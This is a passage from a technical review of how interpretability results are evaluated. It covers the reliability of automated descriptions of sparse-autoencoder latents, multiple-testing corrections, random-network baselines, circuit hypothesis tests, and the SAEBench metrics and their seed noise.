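- *Purity.* The scorer judges which texts express the described concept. The researcher ranks the texts by the latent's activity and, at each text that expresses the concept, computes the share of texts so far that do. Purity is the average of those shares. If only the first and third of three texts express the concept, it is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

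These scores penalize different mistakes. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, but it can still score well on simulation. A description that names the right words but not their context tends to score better on fuzzing than on detection. Purity comes from *FADE* (2025), which argues that any single score can be incomplete or misleading.

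### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much all four scores depend on the pipeline. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

| Choice | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (the SAEs' training text), C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code |
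| Random draw | Five draws of 10 texts from the 100 that most activated the latent |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrase | The original description or one of three rewordings, scored on the same texts |

A fifth experiment kept the pipeline fixed and compared three SAE architectures.

### The intraclass correlation

The main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is the same ratio as the *r* used earlier to predict how the best of many latents would score on a retest. An ICC of 1 means that every latent gets the same score each time. An ICC of 0 means that one run tells you nothing about which latents will score well in the next. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the usual estimate from *k* runs:

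$$\frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)W}$$

Here *B* is *k* times the variance of the latents' average scores, and *W* is the average variance of a latent's own scores. Suppose three latents get these scores in a first draw, followed by one of two possible second draws:

| Latent | First draw | Second draw, stable case | Second draw, unstable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
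| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the stable case *B* is 0.18 and *W* is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.175/0.185 = 0.95. In the unstable case *B* is 0.005 and *W* is 0.122, so the ICC is −0.92. The averages are the same in both cases, so they don't show the difference. A share of variance can't be negative, but Liljequist and colleagues treat a negative estimate as an unlucky one, which is most likely when there are few subjects.

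### New texts change the scores most

An ICC of at least 0.75 is commonly considered good, and one below 0.5 is considered poor. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Random draw | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
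| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

For every scoring method except fuzzing, scores were far more reliable when only the description changed than when the texts changed. In a case that van der Ben and colleagues chose as an illustration, five draws gave nearly identical descriptions of a latent for algebraic equations, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that descriptions agree therefore does not show that the scores agree.

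Part of this instability may be specific to how they ran the test. They define simulation as a prediction for each token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text, and a correlation over a few texts will be noisy. With 20 texts, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from about 0.07 to 0.77.

The version of fuzzing that van der Ben and colleagues tested may have measured very little, so its low ICC under paraphrase (0.24 to 0.27) may not support their conclusion that fuzzing responds to wording instead of meaning. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance. Guessing on 10 correctly and 10 incorrectly marked texts would give scores with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the actual spread in the paraphrase experiment was about 0.10. Scoring the same wording twice would have shown how much of the variation came from the scorer's inconsistency.

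On Pythia-160M, average simulation scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five random draws, but independent draws for 239 latents should give averages within a few hundredths of each other. The draws had the same order on Apertus-8B, with similar averages, so something must have shifted scores across whole runs. A shared random seed may have picked the same ranks from every latent's pool of 100 texts.

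Liljequist and colleagues warn that the one-way ICC, which was used for the draws, is misleading when whole runs shift. They recommend also reporting a consistency ICC, which ignores such shifts. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a consistency ICC of about 0.12 for simulation on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. Both values are still very poor, so the conclusion doesn't change.

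### Steady averages and a changing top ten

Detection behaved more as expected. Its average on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the draws, because errors on single latents mostly cancel in an average over 239 of them. The same effect explains why *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found a CV of only 0.5% for SAEBench's averaged autointerpretability score.

A top-ten list lacks this protection because random error helps determine which latents it includes. For detection scores on Pythia-160M, two lists from different draws shared fewer than one latent on average, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. When only the wording changed, the lists shared about nine.

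The top-ten list can change even when the ICC is decent. Changing the explainer on Pythia-160M gave detection scores an ICC of 0.747, but the two top-ten lists shared only about one latent. Ties could explain this. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05 because each latent is tested with yes-or-no answers on 10 activating and 10 random texts. Many of the 250 latents must therefore have equal scores, and the order in which the code lists them may decide which ones make the top ten.

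This is a problem for anyone who uses the scores to pick latents for steering or close study, but much less of a problem for anyone who only wants the average score.

### Pipeline choices against SAE architecture

To compare the sources of variation, van der Ben and colleagues modeled each score as a sum of random effects, such as one for the corpus and one for the draw, and estimated the variance of each. The table gives each effect's share of the variance in percent, again for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B. These shares exclude variance from lasting differences between latents.

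| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

The four pipeline choices together outweighed architecture on every score in both models. This comparison favors the pipeline choices because it adds up four sources and sets them against one, but the corpus alone also outweighed architecture every time.

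The percentages are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices (the design was only partly crossed) and the printed model has no term for paraphrase or leftover noise. The percentages also depend on which alternatives the researchers tried. For example, four corpora that include computer code will produce more variation than four collections of news articles.

For Apertus-8B, the paper describes all differences between architectures as small. By its own averages, however, BatchTopK (0.70) scores about 0.7 standard deviations higher in detection than Matryoshka (0.62), which is closer to a large difference. But four of the experiments included a run with nominally the same settings (the BatchTopK SAE, the Pile and Gemini Flash as explainer), and average detection in those runs also ranged from 0.62 to 0.70. The apparent advantage of BatchTopK could therefore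 come from an unrecorded difference between runs. If anything, this variation strengthens the paper's warning about comparing scores across papers.

Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a latent may score differently on Wikipedia and the Pile because it is specialised, so the difference isn't always noise. One Pythia latent appeared to represent bacterial infections on the Pile and computer viruses on GitHub, and both descriptions scored well. Specialisation is a weaker explanation for the poor agreement they found between the Pile and C4, because both are general web text. Changing the corpus changes both the kind of text and the particular texts sampled, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Comparing two separate samples of the Pile would help show how much scores vary through sampling alone.

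The corpus also determines which latents a researcher can score. In the corpus experiment, requiring ten activating texts cut the number of Apertus latents from 264 to 130.

The study covers one scorer and one layer in each language model. Using another scorer might not change the results much. In *C²R* (2026), rescoring with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini gave correlations above 0.81 for every SAE method, although two models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

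### A stability check

van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before interpreting a difference in scores:

1. Choose one factor to vary. The default is the random draw, which takes the least effort to repeat and was often the least stable.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times, changing only that factor.
3. Compute the ICC across latents. The pass mark is 0.5.
4. Compute the Jaccard index of the top-*k* lists for each pair of runs and divide it by the value expected by chance, *k*/(2*N* − *k*) for *N* latents. The pass mark for this ratio, called the lift, is 2.

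Their own five-draw experiment on Pythia-160M took about 6,000 model calls and six hours, so most researchers can afford this.

An ICC of at least 0.5 means that at least half of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between latents, but only for the factor tested. A lower ICC can result from noisy scoring or from latents that are all about equally easy to describe. The typical spread of one latent's scores, in the units of the score, is worth reporting alongside the ICC.

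The lift threshold is too lenient. With 250 latents, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share fewer than one latent on average. Sharing five would require a lift of about 16. Reporting the number of shared latents is clearer.

Neither threshold directly tests a comparison of architectures, because that comparison depends on averages. A better test is to score both SAEs on the same corpus with several draws and compute a paired interval across the draws. Passing a threshold also doesn't make a score valid. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions that GPT-4 had rated most confidently. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model write words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

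A score that fails can often be rescued by averaging. If one draw has an ICC of ρ, the average of *m* independent draws has

$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For detection on Pythia-160M, five draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to 0.52, and 14 would raise it to 0.75. Apertus-8B would need 14 draws to reach 0.5. Testing on more texts in each draw should also help. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, scored detection on 50 activating and 50 random texts.

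The accompanying checklist asks every paper to report:

- the corpus, with its size and the kind of text;
- the number of activating examples and how the authors selected them;
- the number of independent draws, with an admission if there was only one;
- the explainer model and its version;
- at least one measure of stability.

The list leaves out the scorer. A paper should also name the scorer and its version, include the prompt, and state how many activating and random texts it used to compute each latent's score.

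## Comparing a result with chance

A score can be stable across prompts, seeds and draws and still mean nothing, because the same analysis might give an equally good score for a network that has learned nothing. In a famous neuroscience example from 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to follow the photographs, because it tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests.

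### Thousands of tests

The same problem arises in searches for latents linked to a model's errors, like Moghadasi and Ghaderi's. If a researcher tests 16,384 latents at the 5% level, about 819 will pass on average even if none of them is related to errors. Repeating the test in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would give about 21,300 false positives in total.

If the latents were independent, the number of false positives would rarely differ from 819 by more than 60, and 1,000 significant latents would be strong evidence that some of the effects were real. But many latents are active on the same prompts, so an unusual sample of prompts can push hundreds of them over the threshold together. The average is still 819, but 1,000 false positives may not be unusual.

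The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. It suits a paper that builds its argument on one latent, but it misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is better for drawing up a list of leads. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results the researcher keeps. For *m* tests and a limit of 5%:

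1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank *i* with the threshold 0.05 × *i*/*m*.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no higher than its threshold. Keep that result and every result ranked before it.

Here is the procedure for ten latents:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
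| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.47, 0.83 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

The third latent stays because the fourth one passes. Without any correction the researcher would keep six latents, and with Bonferroni only one.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. TopK SAEs may not meet this condition, because their latents compete to be active. A stricter version, which holds under any dependence, divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, or about 10.3 for 16,384 latents. Both versions cover only the list as a whole. If a researcher keeps 200 latents and writes about the ten with the neatest descriptions, more than 5% of those ten could easily be false positives.

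### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a harder version of the problem, which no correction for multiple tests will fix. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. Many methods have produced one on random networks:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction, can still look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights.
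- Probes can recover information from randomised embeddings, the vectors that represent words.
- SAEs can find latents that seem interpretable.
- Circuit searches can find circuits, and causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm, can find a match.

The paper's experiments show why more data doesn't help. One experiment trained linear probes on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences, then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. A random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, and a probe can learn from the labels which is which. The probes' success is therefore real and repeatable, but it isn't evidence that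 training gave BERT a representation of sentiment.

A second experiment trained probes on Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through randomised layers. The trained layers did better than the randomised ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. So the trained layers contribute something, but much of the location information the probes recover is already in the embeddings.

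To turn such a comparison into a p-value, the researcher runs the whole analysis on *B* random networks and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is enough for one test, but a researcher who tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 random networks. The researcher can use fewer networks by recording the best layer's score in each one and comparing the real network's best score with those, which makes it a single test. The same method works for latents if the researcher shuffles the labels 1,000 times, repeats all 16,384 tests each time and records only the strongest result. This also accounts for the correlations between latents.

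### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the state of interpretability with psychology's replication crisis, in which questionable research practices produced many false positives. Psychologists responded with preregistration, registered reports, greater statistical power and corrections for multiple tests. The paper calls for similar practices in interpretability but argues that they won't be enough, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

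Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed (such as circuits or linear probes) and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation *e* is the one with the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

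Here *q* is a question drawn from the stated set and *D* measures the error. The researcher then reports the remaining error, its uncertainty, the result for random networks, and any other explanation that does equally well.

The choice of questions matters most. For example, a network might copy its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and output 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B gives the right output for every input. But if the researcher forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 while the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Once the questions include such interventions on both parts, only the circuit with both A and B makes no errors. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

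Few researchers will write out this notation, and the paper doesn't require it. The paper's more practical point is that comparisons with a random baseline are unusually easy in interpretability. A researcher can rerun an experiment on a network with random weights in minutes, whereas a psychologist can't rerun one on a person with randomly connected neurons.

### Random baselines for SAEs

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on randomised versions of the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions kept the trained embeddings and others randomised everything. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated.

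In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* said that interpretability researchers such as Adam Karvonen accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline explained part of them.

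The latents themselves did differ. In randomised models they tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, while in the trained model's later layers they covered a wider range. A latent for the single word "bank" is easy to describe and scores well, so a high average score can't show that an SAE has found anything more abstract. Heap and colleagues measured the range of tokens with the entropy of a latent's activity across them, which is low when one token accounts for most of the activity. Any SAE study could report this entropy beside its interpretability scores.

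*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE instead. It has three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder.* The latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder, which decides when each latent is active, trains normally.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
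- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weights are random. Only the decoder and the activation thresholds train.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on 500 million tokens at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy uses the single best latent for each concept, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing swaps latent values between pairs such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

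| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract overstates how well the baselines compare with trained SAEs. It reports that they match in interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, each the best of three on that measure, and no single baseline did as well on both.

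The soft-frozen decoder, which has the best editing score, isn't very random either. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can end with a similarity of 0.6 to it. The paper correctly calculates that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature.

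The significance tests also show a less dramatic result than the abstract does. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The paper says that about a quarter of the gaps on the last two measures were not significant, but 19 out of 60 is nearly a third. With three seeds on each side, a non-significant gap is weak evidence of equality. For example, the difference between probing scores of 0.721 and 0.692 has a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.08 if the runs are independent.

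The probing result still counts against the benchmark, because random directions came within 0.03 of a trained SAE. A plausible reason is that, among tens of thousands of latents, one will line up with almost any concept by chance. A probing accuracy of 0.72 is therefore very weak evidence that the SAE has learned good directions.

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal, and the paper calls its findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. It recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, with several seeds where feasible, and compare the new SAE with them on each measure separately. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so three baselines with three seeds each would add roughly 108 GPU-hours.

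### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit's faithfulness score also needs a point of comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops five tests. Three compare the circuit with an ideal and two with random circuits.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Procedure | The circuit passes if the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Count the prompts on which each one scores higher | Survives |
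| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to its usual ones | Compare the dependence between the two sets of scores with that after shuffling the prompts | Survives |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge has a larger effect than removing a useless edge more than 90% of the time | Add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from them to learn what useless edges do | Survives for every edge |
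| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Draw 100 random circuits and count how many it beats | Fails |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | The same count, after removing each circuit | Fails |

All five tests use a significance level of 5%, so to pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. The minimality test applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

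Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from a program, so the true circuit was known. Two more came from toy models: the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function. The remaining two, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, did not come from toy models.

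| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The caption of the paper's own table has the meaning of its ticks reversed.)

A circuit that fails the equivalence test may still be close to the model, because the test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The first three tests can also be too easy to pass, because a circuit passes unless the data refute the null hypothesis. With only a handful of prompts, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence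 tests miss a real failure.

The minimality failures are more useful because they suggest improving the circuits by removing edges. Removing about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, barely changed faithfulness.

All four discovered circuits did well against random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This also shows that random circuits are a weak baseline, since removing 10% of the edges at random is likely to remove something essential.

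In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed the test when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did even more damage than removing the entire model, but only when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt rather than with zeros. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

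### Choosing a null baseline

A null baseline should keep everything about the experiment except the thing the claim is about.

| Null baseline | What it keeps | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of each label | Luck, or a probe flexible enough to fit anything |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | A result that comes from the words and the architecture alone |
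| Random layers with trained embeddings | The above and the trained word vectors | A result that the embeddings would give after any layers |
| Random directions | The trained network and its activations | An effect that most directions would have |
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained network and the number of edges | A score that comes from size alone |
| SAE with frozen parts | The language model and the number of latents | A score that comes from having many latents |

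Suppose a sentiment probe gets 85% of reviews right. It might get 50% with shuffled labels, 70% on a model with random weights, and 80% on a model with trained embeddings but random layers. A paper that made only the first comparison would report a tiny p-value and a gain of 35 points, but only 5 of those points depend on the trained layers.

Even those 5 points need careful interpretation, because random layers can destroy information. In the experiment on place names, random layers lowered R² from 0.45 at the embeddings to 0.38. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would score above the random layers but below the embeddings. The simplest remedy is to also train a probe directly on the embeddings.

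In a steering experiment, random directions should have the same length as the real direction, and ideally the same covariance as the activations. The random level for matching latents across seeds, described earlier, is a baseline of this kind. Rotating all the activations at random, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests, tests whether individual neurons are special. This test is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy.

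The null analysis must also include the same selection and tuning steps as the real one. A circuit search picks the best of a vast number of possible circuits, so comparing its result with circuits that were not selected this way is unfair. Running the same search on a randomised network, or scoring the circuit on fresh prompts, is better. Likewise, researchers who tune a probe's settings on the real labels should repeat the tuning for each shuffle of the labels.

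### A small p-value and the wrong variable

All of these tests take the researcher's variables as given. Suppose a probe separates true statements from false ones with a p-value of one in a trillion and beats every baseline. The trained network then represents some difference between the two sets of sentences. But if the researcher made the false statements by swapping in the wrong capital city, the difference might be that "Paris" and "Italy" rarely occur together in that kind of sentence. The researcher has to judge from the sentences whether the difference is truth, because the p-value doesn't measure that.

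The statistician David Freedman argued in 1991 that no statistical technique can replace knowing where the data came from and what the variables mean. He held up the example of John Snow, who investigated London's 1854 cholera epidemic by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. Snow's case that water carried the disease depended on this legwork.

In interpretability, the manual work is mostly reading. The researcher can write down what counts as a true statement, have other people label 100 randomly chosen sentences by that definition, and publish the definition with the labels. If all their labels match the researcher's, the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement is about 3%. The labelers may also notice that all the false sentences are odd in the same way.

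A causal claim also needs a well-defined intervention. Setting an attention head's output to zero is precise, but changing a model's truthfulness isn't until someone specifies what should change and what should stay the same. If steering along a probe's direction halves the number of false answers and steering along random directions has no effect, the probe's direction has a real effect. The researcher still has to read the answers, because the model may just be outputting "I don't know" more often.

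## Comparing methods on standard benchmarks

A null baseline shows whether a result beats chance. To learn whether one method beats another, researchers have to run both on the same tasks with the same metric, but for years each team chose its own tasks and metrics. Shared benchmarks are meant to standardize these choices. The two main ones are SAEBench, which covers only sparse autoencoders, and MIB, which also covers circuits.

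### SAEBench

Most designers of new SAEs used to judge them by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, treat this as a proxy, since nobody wants reconstructions for their own sake. They trained over 200 SAEs with seven architectures, using the same data in the same order, and scored them on eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
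|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Autointerpretability | How well a description predicts when a latent is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents are enough to recognise a concept |
| Feature absorption | How often specific latents take over cases that a general one should cover |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
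| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents makes a biased probe ignore the source of its bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves probes for other concepts unharmed |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or person and leaves other facts alone |

The main finding was that improving the proxy doesn't reliably improve the other metrics. The best example is the Matryoshka SAE, which has nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the activations on their own. This pushes general concepts into the smallest group. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. However, the results page, Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, rates them only "near best" on sparse probing. Larger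 SAEs also reconstructed activations better and had higher autointerpretability scores, but most architectures got worse at keeping concepts separate as they grew.

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into one score, because the metrics differ in scale and noise and users care about different things. Later problems with two of the metrics support that decision.

### How four of the metrics work

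*Sparse probing* tests how well a few latents can sort text into two classes, such as French and not French. It picks the *k* latents whose average activity differs most between the two classes, trains a logistic regression on those latents alone and tests it on new text. The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets, and the main results use *k* = 1. A later addition, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and uses cross-validation to choose the regularisation strength.

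*SCR* starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set is male and every nurse is female. The probe can get the right answers from profession or from gender. The researcher then sets the *N* latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on a balanced set of people. If those latents contain gender and nothing else, the probe should now rely on profession. The score is

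$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where *A* is accuracy on the balanced set and the clean probe is one trained without the bias. If the biased probe gets 60%, the clean probe 95% and the biased probe without the gender latents 81%, the score is 21/35 = 0.6.

*TPP* trains one probe for each of several professions. It then removes the *N* latents that matter most to one profession and measures how much accuracy every probe loses:

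$$\text{TPP} = \text{average loss for the targeted profession} - \text{average loss for the others}$$

If removing the attorney latents costs the attorney probe 20 percentage points and the other probes 2 points each, the result is 0.18. (The SAEBench paper prints the formula with the opposite sign.)

*RAVEL* is the causal editing test from the last section, which used Paris and Tokyo as an example. It trains a mask to select which latents to copy from one city to the other. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two.

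SCR and TPP both remove a fixed number of latents, *N*, and the right number is unknown. A concept might occupy two latents in one SAE and 40 in another. The main SAEBench results use *N* = 20. Karvonen and colleagues found similar rankings of architectures for *N* from 5 to 50, but not for *N* = 500.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

David Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). The audit leaves out unlearning because that evaluation needs chat models. It also leaves out absorption, which Chanin helped to implement, because absorption diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality.

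SAEBench requires its metrics to be deterministic, so that everyone who scores the same SAE gets the same number. Fixing the seed achieves this, but the score still depends on which examples and latents are sampled with that seed. Chanin therefore scored one public Gemma 2 2B SAE with 65,000 latents under five evaluation seeds. Because the SAE was the same each time, any spread in its scores comes from changing the seed, which is called reseed noise.

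| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
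| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |

The CV exaggerates the contrast between the two TPP rows because their standard deviations are the same, but the mean score is close to zero when only ten latents are removed. The ten-latent result is still bad, since the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by more than the mean score itself for the difference to mean much.

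The RAVEL score varies less than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Those scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the actual figure was 0.001. This is probably because a mask that copies more latents changes the intended fact more often but also damages other facts more often, so the variations in the two scores cancel out. A paper that reports only one of the two scores therefore reports a noisier measure.

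### The smallest reliable difference

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If one score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation σ√2. Chanin estimated σ from five runs, which leaves four degrees of freedom and a *t* multiplier of 2.78. Two SAEs scored once each must therefore differ by at least

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

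for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. For SCR with 500 latents, *s* is 0.022, so the gap has to be about 0.086.

Averaging over *S* evaluation seeds for each SAE lowers the threshold to

$$t_{2S-2} \times s \times \sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives 2.27 *s* for three seeds and 1.46 *s* for five, or 0.050 and 0.032 in the SCR example. The audit states the same formula but gives rounded values of 1.6 *s* and 1.0 *s*, which leave out the √2. Anyone who uses those values will accept differences that are too small.

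The worked comparison below uses Chanin's published scores for a smaller, 16,000-latent SAE from the same collection. Each entry is an average over five seeds, and the threshold pools the standard deviations of the two SAEs.

| Score | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Gap needed | Better SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.010 | Smaller |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.001 | Neither |
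| Autointerpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.005 | Larger |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.003 | Larger |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.012 | Smaller |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.019 | Unclear |

Five seeds are enough to tell which SAE scores better in most of the comparisons, but the answer depends on the metric. It differs even between the two versions of sparse probing. More seeds won't resolve these differences, because the metrics measure different things.

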